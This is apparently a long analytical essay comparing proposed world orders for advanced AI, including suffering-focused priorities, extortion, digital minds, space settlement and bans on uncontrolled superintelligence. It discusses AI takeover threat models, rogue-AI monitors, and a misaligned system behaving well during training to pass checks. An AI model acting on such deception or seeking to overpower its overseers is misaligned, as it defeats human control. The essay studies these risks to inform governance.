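Better ways to make commitments could also make threats more dangerous. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to give way, unless the other has just done the same. Clifton worries that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, will rush to make such commitments, including to carry out threats. Inspections might reveal a doomsday device before anyone finishes it, but they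 also give a state more reason to build one, since a commitment is useful only if the other side can see it. Drexler's structured transparency would therefore have to reveal preparations for a threat without making the threat more convincing.

The night watchman's ban on extortion is mainly meant to ensure fairness, so it matters most when a threat works and the victim accepts a bad deal. Suffering-focused values give a different reason for the ban, which is strongest when the victim refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. If the threat was to create a trillion minds in agony, the result of refusing could be far worse than the unfair deal.

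A suffering-focused order could prohibit threats to create suffering. A ban on all threats would go too far, since, as a commenter on the agenda points out, the legal system is a set of collective threats that help people behave better. The narrower rule would allow MAIM's threat to disable a data centre but prohibit a threat to torment copies of the enemy's citizens.

The agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation also includes a precaution called a surrogate goal, which Baumann proposed. Developers would give an AI an additional aversion to something harmless, such as a meaningless pattern on a screen, so that an extortionist would threaten to display the pattern instead of hurting someone. The extortionist could still extract concessions, but carrying out the threat would cause no suffering. The precaution would work only if extortionists believed that the AI cared about the pattern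 as much as it cared about real victims.

Clifton agrees that a singleton, or single dominant actor, would at first sight make conflict less likely, at least once it had achieved dominance, but he doubts that the full analysis is so simple. A singleton controlled by a sadist would replace the risk of conflict with a risk of deliberate cruelty.

### Suffering minds and the settlement of space

Under suffering-focused values, the order's core prohibitions include creating suffering digital minds on a large scale. The grand-challenge lists treat these minds mostly as a subject for research into rights, but an owner could make billions of copies before a legislature had settled what they were, and the copies couldn't leave the computers they run on. A suffering-focused order would therefore limit mass copying before anyone knew for certain which systems could suffer.

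Persuading people to care about digital minds would not be enough, and DiGiovanni warns that it could backfire. People who see such lives as valuable in themselves may create many more of them, including some that are miserable. A rule to protect digital minds has to cover how they would live, as well as whether they have legal standing.

Suffering-focused values add unrestricted space settlement to the list as a danger in itself. Ord and MacAskill want to delay settlement until people have reflected. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) sees about a 70 per cent chance that even settlement under human control would cause more suffering than it prevented, ignoring compromises between people with different values. Capturing more of the stars' energy would allow vastly more computation, and total suffering would rise unless very little of that computation involved suffering.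 Vinding adds an argument from Daniel Deudney and Phil Torres that settlers would live in constant fear of one another and often be at war.

Tomasik takes seriously the reply that aliens might settle the same region if humans didn't. Suppose settlement guided by human values causes half a unit of suffering and alien settlement causes one unit. Humans should then settle the region if the chance that aliens otherwise would is above 50 per cent. But if there is an even chance that human values stop guiding the settlement and the result is as bad as alien settlement, the expected suffering from human settlement rises to 0.75 units, and the chance of alien settlement has to exceed 75 per cent. Tomasik finds such a high probability hard to defend, though he remains unsure whether settlement would be harmful overall.

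He still argues against trying to stop space settlement, and would rather bargain for conditions, such as no spreading of wildlife and no simulations that contain suffering. An outright ban on settlement is therefore labeled "rejected", and a ban on these uses of space is labeled "stated".

### Why extinction loses its place at the top

An order that is better at keeping humanity alive may be worse at preventing vast suffering. In an invented example, Order A leaves a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 2 per cent chance of vast suffering, while Order B leaves a 10 per cent chance of extinction but only a 0.5 per cent chance of vast suffering. In both cases, the future is good if neither happens.

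If a good future is worth 1, extinction 0 and vast suffering −*k*, order A is worth 0.97 − 0.02*k* and order B is worth 0.895 − 0.005*k*. B is better when *k* is greater than 5.

| *k* | Value of order A | Value of order B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.845 |
| 100 | −1.03 | 0.395 |

The number *k* combines how much suffering there is with how much it matters. A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, would also choose B if the bad future had more than five times as much suffering as the good one had happiness. Someone who thinks nothing has positive value would count the good future as 0 at best, and would prefer B for any positive *k*.

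Counting extinction as 0, however, overlooks differences between the futures that could follow it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) notes that these futures could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain. A pandemic might end human history without any settlement of space, whereas a superintelligence that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxy. Tomasik expects that even a superintelligence with a goal as pointless as making paperclips would do science, perhaps with experiments on sentient creatures. Uncontrolled superintelligence therefore stays near the top of a suffering-focused list, even though extinction does not.

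DiGiovanni discusses MacAskill's argument that extinction should stay first on the list because survivors can reflect and change course if they find that suffering matters most. DiGiovanni replies that in futures with s-risks, ordinary human values tend to have already lost control. For example, settlers who left before reflecting might be too far apart to coordinate. This reply weakens MacAskill's argument but doesn't defeat it, because some survivors could still change course.

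### Why many holders would still cooperate

Preferring order B does not commit anyone to welcoming extinction, let alone causing it. Knutsson and Vinding point out that many suffering-focused views include rules against killing or count death as a harm. In his book, Vinding writes that successfully reducing suffering almost certainly requires a firm commitment to non-violence.

Tomasik's reasons are more strategic. He thinks people who want to develop AI and settle space will probably do so whatever anyone else wants, and that stopping them would take "extreme measures". He would rather have a good chance of getting part of what he wants than a tiny chance of getting all of it. To illustrate with invented numbers, a 50 per cent chance of a bargain that prevents a fifth of future suffering would prevent 10 per cent of it on average, compared with 1 per cent for a 1 per cent chance of preventing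 all of it. He also estimates a 30 per cent chance that settlement would reduce suffering, in which case stopping it would do harm.

People with different values also meet repeatedly. Tomasik compares their choices to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the most successful strategies in Robert Axelrod's tournaments of that game never defected first. Open hostility could also give reducing suffering a bad name, although nearly everyone cares about it to some extent. These reasons to cooperate are strongest while suffering reducers are a weak minority. A group that could impose its will would also need a moral reason, such as the commitment to non-violence.

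### Whether the weights are defensible

Classical utilitarians would object to giving suffering any extra weight, since that could mean giving up an enormous amount of happiness to prevent a smaller amount of misery. Knutsson and Vinding answer that the two are morally different, because a person in agony is a victim who may reject the claim that other people's joy makes up for it, while nobody suffers because a happy person never existed. The argument is strongest against creating happy people at the expense of tormented ones. It is less persuasive about extinction, which also kills people who want to live.

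The Center for Reducing Suffering describes another objection, that evolution has skewed human intuitions towards the negative and so made suffering seem more important than it is. But evolution may also have made the worst pain more intense than the greatest pleasure, in which case the intuition would be partly accurate, at least for animals and people. The intuition would be less reliable for digital minds, because their designers might be able to make their happiness as intense as their suffering.

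People who reject these views may still have to take them into account. Suppose someone gives a 90 per cent chance to a view on which *k* is 1 and a 10 per cent chance to one on which it is 50. The weighted average of *k* is 5.9, enough to favour order B. Averaging in this way assumes that value can be compared on a common scale across the two views, which philosophers dispute. It also means that an extreme view can dominate the result if its *k* is large enough.

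### Whether s-risks are too unlikely

DiGiovanni accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, because there is no direct evidence for them and most agents have reasons to pursue goals other than making anyone suffer. But DiGiovanni argues that most of the mechanisms that could lead to s-risks have precedents, and that technology could give people both more power to cause suffering and access to space.

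The result of the invented example depends heavily on the probabilities. If the chances of vast suffering were 100 times smaller, at 0.02 per cent under A and 0.005 per cent under B, B would be better only if *k* exceeded about 600. Only a very strong priority for suffering, or an immense difference in scale, would then justify accepting nine extra percentage points of extinction risk. DiGiovanni also argues that extra effort may go further because so few people work on s-risks. That is a reason for a donor to fund the research, but it doesn't show that a world order should accept more extinction risk.

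Many of the prohibitions would require giving up much less than that. A ban on threats to create suffering sacrifices almost nothing of value, so even a small probability of such threats could justify it. Limits on copying digital minds would be expensive if the economy came to depend on such copies, so they would need stronger evidence.

### Whether prevention needs intolerable surveillance

Inspectors trying to prevent s-risks could concentrate on the largest computing facilities, because suffering several orders of magnitude beyond today's would probably take enormous computing power. They would miss a sadist with a few machines, which is terrible for the victims but is not an s-risk. If any computer might hold a suffering mind, catching such cases too might require access to every computer, which would be at least as intrusive as the recording devices Bostrom imagined.

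Inspectors would still need to know what to look for, and philosophers disagree about whether digital minds can suffer at all. Inspectors could check the number and type of minds more easily than what those minds experience. Messages between stars take years, so inspectors could not supervise distant colonies, and conditions on settlement would have to take effect before launch.

Some preventive measures would not need an enforcer. DiGiovanni recommends research on AI systems that bargain without destructive conflict, and Baumann's surrogate goals would work inside the AI. Suffering-focused planners also have their own reason to limit surveillance, since a system able to search every large computer would be valuable to the kind of ruler they most fear.

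## The shared prohibition: uncontrolled superintelligence

The proposals differ on surveillance, space, extinction and much else, but most of them forbid a superintelligence that nobody controls. What this prohibition means varies between proposals, and at least two never mention uncontrolled superintelligence.

### How each text words it

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* requires the watchman to prevent "comparably powerful ASIs that aren't aligned to it". This ban is very broad because it covers any such ASI not aligned to the watchman itself, even one that served the French government perfectly. Arbital lists preventing "all hostile superintelligences" among its possible pivotal acts. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes Yudkowsky as wanting an act strong enough to "prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later".

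Hendrycks and colleagues write that "survival is threatened" whether a rival state loses control of its AI or keeps it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI takeover first among the grand challenges and describes the danger as AI "misaligned with and able to overpower humanity". All these texts are labeled "stated".

Even an unlikely development can be a grand challenge. MacAskill and Moorhouse count a development as one if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent of the gap between immediate painless extinction and the best possible civilization. Suppose a takeover would be as bad as extinction and a future without one would be half as good as the best. Decisions that changed the chance of takeover by 0.2 percentage points would then meet this threshold. Someone who put the risk of takeover at only 1 per cent could therefore agree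 that takeover belongs on the list, as long as preparation could remove a fifth of that risk.

Drexler (2018) relies more on how people build AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* describes AI services that each work "in bounded time with bounded resources". A translation system might know all of chemistry and a great deal about human motives, but it would only turn one text into another. Some services would be agents that make plans, including military plans. Drexler expects the most senior human decision-makers to insist on choosing between options, because they won't want to give up their power.

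This 2018 picture is labeled "implied" because it would fail if someone released a capable AI with an open-ended goal. Drexler's example is a system trained to maximize money, with unrestricted internet access and no checks. But he worries more about what organizations want than about whether they can align their AI. His later work on defensive stability is more explicit, because its monitors would look for rogue AI.

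A questioner at the talk suggested that a single system able to learn and do everything would be more useful than separate services. Drexler doubted that learning everything is one coherent task, and asked what reward could train a system in both organic chemistry and ancient Greek. Companies have since trained single models that handle both, which weakens his reply. But a general model can still do its work as a series of limited tasks.

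Bostrom's 2005 list of coordination problems is labeled "silent" because it leaves out uncontrolled superintelligence. A singleton could stop a hostile superintelligence built later, but a machine that escaped its makers and conquered the world would also fit his definition, although it would be a bad singleton. The economic argument for Paretotopia is also labeled "silent", since it concerns parties that already control what they own. Existential security and viatopia are labeled at least "implied", because neither is compatible with a high risk that AI kills everyone.

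Not every text contains the prohibition, so the claim that it is shared holds only in the weak sense that no order would have succeeded if an AI had taken power from everyone against their will. The same is true of almost any plan for the future, and a government couldn't use this fact to decide which projects to stop.

### Four different bans

A government that wanted to enforce the prohibition would have to choose between at least four rules:

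- Nobody may build superintelligence at all.
- Nobody may build it without proof that it is aligned.
- Nobody may build it alone or in secret.
- Nobody may use it to take over the world.

Apart from the total ban, each of these rules can be broken while the others are kept. An international project could openly build a system that nobody had shown to be aligned. A state could secretly build an aligned system and never use it against anyone. A faction could seize a system that many countries had jointly built with every precaution.

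| Order | Any building | Without proof of alignment | Alone or in secret | Use for takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI treaty draft | Stated, until people can do it safely | Stated | Stated | Implied |
| Night watchman | Rejected | Stated | Implied | Stated |
| Pivotal act | Silent | Stated | Silent | Silent |
| MAIM | Rejected | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Grand challenges | Silent | Implied | Silent | Stated |
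| Defensive stability | Silent | Implied | Silent | Stated |
| Bostrom's 2005 note | Silent | Silent | Silent | Stated |

The rule these texts state most often is a ban on using superintelligence to take over, which concerns people more than misaligned machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence, separately from AI takeover. The paper only implies a demand for proof of alignment, by warning that a misaligned system could behave well in training, so anyone who waited for bad behaviour would be too late.

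Almost none of the proposals support permanently banning superintelligence, and even the treaty draft would eventually allow it to be built. Arbital's card game includes a joker that stops anyone from ever drawing an ace, an outcome the entry calls "not necessarily good". Hendrycks and colleagues mainly object to a state pursuing an intelligence recursion quickly and alone. They end their strategy with the hope that economic growth and détente will make room for a slow recursion, with many states supervising it and sharing the benefits.

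### A second state finishes an aligned superintelligence

Suppose one of these orders is in force when a second state finishes building a superintelligence. Inspectors judge the system aligned, meaning it reliably does what that state's government wants.

| Order | Who could stop it | Who audits it | Who could permit it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night watchman | The watchman | The watchman | The watchman, under its treaty |
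| Pivotal act | The group whose AI carried out the act | Nobody named | The same group |
| MIRI treaty draft | Any party with credible evidence | Treaty inspectors | The United States and China together |
| MAIM | Any rival able to sabotage it | Rivals' spies, and inspectors if states agree on them | Rivals, by negotiation |
| Defensive stability | Other states, if it makes offensive weapons | Monitors that both sides trust | No permission needed |
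| d/acc | Nobody, outside an emergency pause | Nobody named | No permission needed |
| Grand challenges and existential security | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Bostrom's singleton | The singleton | The singleton | The singleton |

In each of these orders, the decision depends on more than the inspectors' verdict. The night watchman would check whether the new system might do anything the watchman has a duty to prevent, and a system that obeys its government might invade a neighbour when told to. To pass, the system would have to refuse such commands, even from the state that owned it. The watchman must also remain stronger than the new system. If the state finished an equally strong system without the watchman noticing, the order would already have failed.

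A pivotal act aimed only at hostile systems would in principle leave an aligned one alone. In Arbital's card game, an aligned system is a red ace, which ends the game well. But the people who carried out the act would have to decide whether to believe the inspectors, and that depends on how often they think alignment succeeds. If 20 of 400 projects produce an aligned superintelligence, inspectors who classify both aligned and unaligned systems with 95 per cent accuracy will pass 19 of the 20 aligned systems and 19 of the 380 others, so half the systems that pass are unaligned. If half of all projects succeeded, only 5 per cent of the systems that passed would be unaligned. Two people who trust the inspectors equally could therefore disagree about whether to let the second state keep its system.

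Under MAIM, good news about alignment could make rivals more afraid. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one possible outcome in which an American superintelligence project keeps control of its AI and never reaches superintelligence, yet China still condemns it as a severe escalation. They expect a state to lose its project if any rival considers the risk unacceptable, whatever inspectors conclude. Rivals would also have to act early, because a finished superintelligence might be able to defend itself. Deterrence would probably be over by the time inspectors had a complete system to examine.

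The remaining proposals are more permissive. Drexler's monitors would watch how the state used its AI, especially whether it built offensive weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse might see some benefit in a second superintelligence, since they want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to frontier AI. A world with one superintelligence is especially vulnerable to a takeover by its owner. If there were two, their owners could restrain each other, though they could also fight.

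Bostrom's singleton would be the least tolerant of a newcomer state, unless that state accepted its authority. It could contain many independent agents with their own goals, but none strong enough to overrule it. Bostrom notes that an agency with a decisive lead could use its technology to prevent others from catching up, especially in areas essential to its security. This reasoning applies even if the newcomer's AI is safe.

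### What anyone had agreed to by December 2026

Outside these proposals, the best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This is closer to a demand for proof of alignment and public consent than to an unconditional ban. A letter called *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July 2026, and neither document has legal force.

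A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes further and would ban superintelligence permanently. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, companies would also have to suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety requirements. The government could break up companies that violated the law, and their executives could go to prison for decades. The sponsors proposed the bill in September 2026. It has not yet become law, and in December Sanders said he would revive it in January.

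The bill would cover AI that exceeds the human brain's abilities in most functions or that could threaten humanity. This definition is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. A system slightly better than people at most things would qualify, and so might a specialized system good only at designing pathogens. TechRadar points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had gone too far.

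AI companies prefer conditions to a ban. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing AI progress enough for safety to keep up. On 30 November he outlined possible legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes. Companies would have to assess the risks before training or internally using an advanced model, and a government could block models that failed independent tests. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar replied that the law must ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

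Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a milder version of this. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports a two-week wait before each new frontier model may help with research on its successors. The legal wait Amodei suggests would be four to six times as long. Anthropic can drop its rule at any time, and no other company has to follow it. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote on the same day that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They would make progress past each threshold depend on safeguards, so they too expect superintelligence to exist.

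The White House accord of September 2026 is closest to the rule about proof, though it concerns procedures and doesn't require any particular result. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would not be breaking the law.

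The United States and China agreed that month on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Despite its name, the dialogue may be about ordinary models, because the White House uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but such an exchange wouldn't oblige either country to test its models.

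Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. If both armies kept to this, an accidental war would be less likely, but people could still use AI to take over, because a general who orders an AI to conquer a neighbour is involved in the decision. At the summit of Pacific leaders in the same city, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A treaty to ban or license superintelligence has little chance while that remains American policy.

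None of these agreements would require the United States or China to disclose a secret superintelligence project. If either country finished one, it could use the incident channel to tell the other, but the channel is meant for serious incidents, and a government might not consider completing its own project to be one.

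## The prohibitions that only some proposals contain

The proposals agree much less about what an order must prevent besides uncontrolled superintelligence. The table compares eight of them on eleven prohibitions, using the same five labels as before.

The singleton column covers only Bostrom's 2005 note, and the MAIM column covers deterrence without the nonproliferation measures that go with it. Drexler's column covers defensive stability. The existential security column combines Ord's views with MacAskill's, and the suffering-focused column combines the views of several writers who might not accept every label in it. "Ruinous competition" means competition that does lasting damage even if nobody attacks.

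| Prohibition | Singleton | Night watchman | Pivotal act | MAIM | Drexler | Existential security | Grand challenges | Suffering-focused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncontrolled superintelligence | Silent | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Implied |
| War and conquest | Stated | Stated | Silent | Silent | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Weapons of mass destruction in small hands | Silent | Stated | Silent | Implied | Stated | Stated | Stated | Silent |
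| Seizure of power by a few | Stated | Implied | Silent | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Implied |
| Lock-in | Silent | Stated | Silent | Silent | Silent | Stated | Stated | Silent |
| Early claims to space | Stated | Stated | Silent | Silent | Silent | Stated | Stated | Implied |
| Extortion | Silent | Stated | Silent | Rejected | Left to incentives | Implied | Stated | Stated |
| Mistreatment of digital minds | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Stated | Stated | Stated |
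| Tampering with the enforcer | Stated | Stated | Implied | Stated | Implied | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Mass manipulation | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Stated | Stated | Silent |
| Ruinous competition | Stated | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Implied | Stated | Stated |

### What most lists contain, and what few do

No prohibition appears in all eight columns. If stated and implied prohibitions both count, uncontrolled superintelligence and a seizure of power by a few appear in seven, and war and conquest in six. Weapons of mass destruction held by individuals or small groups, early claims to space, and tampering with the enforcer each appear in five, though not the same five. Extortion and ruinous competition appear in four, lock-in and the mistreatment of digital minds in three, and mass manipulation in two.

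Every prohibition appears in more than one column, but the table makes the rarest ones look more widely accepted than they are. MacAskill co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the source of the grand-challenge column, and his work is also the source of the existential-security column's labels for manipulation and digital minds. The ban on mass manipulation therefore comes only from MacAskill and his colleagues. Without his work, only the suffering-focused column would include protection for digital minds.

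Existential security and the grand challenges have the longest lists, with ten of the eleven prohibitions each. Neither specifies an enforcer, so neither prohibits tampering with one. A pivotal act includes only two of the prohibitions, although an AI able to shut down every rival project might be powerful enough to enforce all eleven.

### Why the gaps are there

Authors leave out a prohibition when they don't expect the danger, when they mind the outcome less than others do, or when they want somebody else to deal with it. The first is a difference in threat model, the second in values, and the third in scope. Some omissions involve more than one.

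Some proposals do not prohibit war because their scope is narrower. A pivotal act would stop only rival AI projects, and MAIM would stop only bids for AI dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues report that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within a decade at 10 per cent or more, but their remedy is to build chip factories elsewhere. Existential security is rated "stated" because MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, wants to prevent wars that could kill billions even if humanity would survive them. He worries that such a war could destroy today's democracies and leave the world less trusting and less open-minded, effects that a small war of conquest might not have.

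The pivotal act proposal omits a prohibition on individuals or small groups having weapons of mass destruction for the same reason. So does Bostrom's note, which concerns rivalry between the most powerful agencies. Suffering-focused work omits it because of its values, since an attack that killed a billion people would be terrible without being an s-risk. But if MacAskill is right about how a catastrophe would change the survivors, such an attack could make later cruelty more likely, and the prohibition would then be labeled "implied" for suffering-focused work.

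Pivotal acts are the only proposal that doesn't prohibit a seizure of power by a few. Their defenders would give one group decisive power and settle later what it may do, so this omission is also a limit of scope. MAIM is rated "stated", but its prohibition covers only states that try to dominate other states. Under MAIM, rivals would have no reason to intervene against a general who used robots to take over his own country unless he then sought dominance abroad. The night watchman is rated "implied" because *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* mentions only authoritarian rule that AI makes permanent. The watchman could hardly prevent that if it let a small group install such a regime.

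Whether an order forbids tampering with its enforcer depends mostly on whether it has an enforcer, which again depends on the order's scope. MAIM is the doubtful case, since states enforce it on one another. The closest thing to tampering under MAIM is burying a data centre where rivals can't reach it, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to do that. The prohibition is "implied" for a pivotal act because the AI has to keep working until the act is complete. It is also "implied" in Drexler's proposal because a compromised monitor could hide an attack.

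The proposals that don't prohibit ruinous competition omit it for different reasons. The night watchman is a temporary peacekeeper, so slow economic damage falls outside its role. Hendrycks and colleagues foresee companies and armies handing one decision after another to AI, but they still urge states to compete because they think a state that falls behind can't shape events. Drexler focuses on military competition. The table marks existential security as "implied" because MacAskill wants to slow the intelligence explosion, which wouldn't work if states kept racing. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a country with legal protections for digital beings could lose ground to one without them, so competition could undo other prohibitions in the table.

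The proposals disagree about space mostly because they address different threats. The pivotal-act, MAIM and defensive-stability proposals address dangers on Earth, some of which may be only a few years away. MacAskill expects the scramble for space to follow soon afterwards. The suffering-focused entry is labeled "implied" because Tomasik rejects an outright ban on settlement but wants conditions on it, which would be useless if probes left before the conditions were in place.

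People's views on lock-in depend more on their values. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering need not object to permanence as such, and might welcome a permanent ban on torture. In his note, Bostrom mentions that a singleton might last forever but doesn't call for a limit on its term. MacAskill and Moorhouse are much stricter. They would count a technology as a grand challenge if it might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize just 1 per cent of all resources. MAIM and defensive stability don't address lock-in because they concern how states treat one another now.

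Extortion has the most varied labels because the proposals differ on what threats are for. MAIM works by threatening sabotage, so its label for a general ban on coercive threats is "rejected", though it could coexist with a ban on threats made only for profit. Drexler's label is "left to incentives" because he prefers warnings to threats but accepts that states will keep "a full range of threats" available. The existential-security label is "implied" because MacAskill and Moorhouse think the future would probably have low value if groups got their way by coercion instead of trade.

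Bans on extortion and on cruelty to digital minds overlap. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a criminal who threatens to harm a simulation of the victim's family. The threat could work even if nobody knew whether the simulation could feel anything. It would also work best on people who care about digital minds, so a society that protected such minds might attract more of these threats.

The proposals differ on digital minds partly because of values and partly because the facts are uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues would postpone decisions on AI rights, because nobody is likely to know soon whether AI is conscious and rights would be hard to take back. An AI agent takes seconds to copy while a person takes decades to raise, so AIs with property and votes could soon outnumber humans. This is an argument against granting rights, not for cruelty, so MAIM is marked "silent" rather than "rejected".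 MacAskill sees more danger in neglect, since he expects almost all future beings to be digital. He also estimates that suffering should weigh about four to ten times as much as happiness. That range falls on both sides of five, which was the threshold in the earlier choice between orders A and B if the good and bad futures were equally large.

Orders that keep the peace between states mostly don't cover mass manipulation, because it involves no weapon or invasion. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with part of it in their proposals for domestic law, which would give AI agents a duty not to lie, similar to the rules on perjury and fraud. An agent could still mislead people by leaving things out. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the danger more seriously, partly because large sums are already spent on influencing people. They put annual spending at perhaps $10 billion on propaganda and hundreds of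 billions on digital advertising.

### Orders that forbid one another

MAIM is meant to prevent the kind of lead that a pivotal act needs. Hendrycks and colleagues criticize the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for suggesting an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They picture a desert compound full of AI chips and top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily spot it, and China would not wait for the United States to finish and dictate terms. A team planning a pivotal act would need a similar project. It might intend to disable dangerous projects and then stop, but a rival could not verify that from outside, and the act would disable the rival's projects too.

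A singleton built by one state has the same problem. Bostrom warns that creating one by force is risky while others still have significant power, but that trying to prevent one can also be costly and risky. Once a singleton existed, it would have to forbid the sabotage that MAIM depends on. A night watchman created by treaty could avoid this conflict, as long as every power able to sabotage it preferred to let it exist.

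MacAskill would consider giving one country a lead so that it could slow down without falling behind. He thinks China might agree if the United States made credible promises to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. He thinks the United States should want to make these promises because 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie. The two are equal on average, so the guaranteed share is better only for a government that values the first slices more than the last. China would also want to be able to sabotage the project in case the United States broke its word, which would reintroduce MAIM.

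An enforcer that protects itself also makes it harder to keep options open. The night watchman would resist any change to its aims unless the major powers agreed, while MacAskill wants new institutions to lapse after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. Suppose there are five major powers, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of wanting the watchman to retire. All five would want this only 77 per cent of the time, so a consensus rule would keep the watchman in the other 23 per cent of cases, usually because one power objected. If renewal required consensus instead, and each power had a 95 per cent chance of wanting to keep the watchman, it would lapse in 23 per cent of cases, again usually because one power objected.

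Somebody also has to decide which countries count as major powers. The rules proposed in the night-watchman essay would not name them, so the watchman might have to decide which countries are allowed to retire it, and that decision would affect its own survival.

Rapid growth into space conflicts with a moratorium on claims. MacAskill estimates that leaving space resources alone would lower the eventual ceiling on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion, which seems to remove much of the abundance in Drexler's Paretotopia. The incentive for peace would shrink much less than the wealth, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that people could use 100 times as much energy as today by capturing the sunlight on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts. If wealth grew in proportion, a party with logarithmic utility would need about an 87 per cent chance of success for a grab to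 be worthwhile, compared with 91 per cent after thousandfold growth.

The pressure to break the moratorium would grow later. If output doubled every two and a half years, as in one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, a hundredfold expansion would take about 17 years. States used to that pace would then have to slow down or look beyond Earth. MacAskill suggests a limited rule that might be easier to keep, under which no country or company could harness most of the sun's output this century. That would allow a good deal of growth in space but prevent anyone from using it to dominate everyone else.

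Rights for digital minds create a less obvious conflict between the proposals. MacAskill suggests paying AIs for their labour, which could slow the intelligence explosion and give them less reason to seize power. But Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AIs with property could outgrow the human population, which could lead to humans losing control.

### A state launches self-replicating probes

Suppose a state sends small self-replicating probes to several nearby stars and claims whatever they reach. The probes are unarmed, and the launch harms nobody on Earth.

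MacAskill and Moorhouse think that such missions could follow soon after the first industry in space, because a probe needs to carry only information and enough machinery to start building. At perfect efficiency, accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in nine hours. The probe could reach any of the ten nearest star systems in around a decade. Its owner might then defend the system by spreading dust that would destroy attackers arriving near the speed of light.

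An order would have to stop the probes before launch or very soon afterwards. If other states noticed a month late, a radio command to turn back would not reach the probes until more than eight years after their launch, by which time they could have passed the nearest star, about four light years away. A pursuer at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would need over nine years to catch them, ignoring the time it spent accelerating.

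Bostrom's singleton would have to prevent the launch of colonizing probes or control the colonies they founded, since independent colonies within reach would end its status as a singleton. He allows for many singletons in the universe if they are too far apart to affect one another. Probes sent to a distant enough galaxy might therefore found a second singleton without threatening the first, but nearby stars are too close.

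The night watchman would also stop the state's probes, as it would stop Singapore's in the essay's example. The essay does not work out how space should later open to claims, so no one could tell the state when it might try again. One fallback version of the watchman would rely on diplomacy because countries had refused to give it enough force. That version could warn the state and rally others against it, but it could do nothing about a probe that had already left.

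Under MAIM, rivals would probably not try to stop the probes. A colony four light years away could not send anything useful home for at least eight years, so founding one would be a poor way to gain a strategic monopoly. Probes that built solar farms near the sun would alarm rivals much more, because their owner could gain an enormous advantage on Earth. Hendrycks and colleagues don't discuss either case, but states that would sabotage a data centre to prevent a monopoly might well attack a launch site for the same reason.

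Defensive stability gives states no reason to stop an unarmed probe. Drexler writes that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", so the monitors and defences he proposes might be able to detect and prevent a launch, but they would have no instructions to do so. States would have a reason to stop the probe if inspectors decided that a machine able to copy itself could also build weapons out of their sight.

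A pivotal act includes no rule about claims to property, so the group that carried it out would decide what to do. The act might still have to cover the probes, because machines that can build an industrial base around another star could presumably build computers there and train a superintelligence. Destroying every dangerous project on Earth would not prevent that.

Ord and MacAskill would oppose the launch because it settles who owns the stars before people have thought about it. MacAskill reports Ord's suggestion that new space laws allow travel beyond the solar system only for verified scientific purposes. The state could call its mission scientific, but that would be hard to defend for a probe designed to copy itself and claim territory. Without a clear ban, MacAskill expects the rule to be "seizers keepers", meaning that whoever takes territory keeps it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add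 that a ban would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could.

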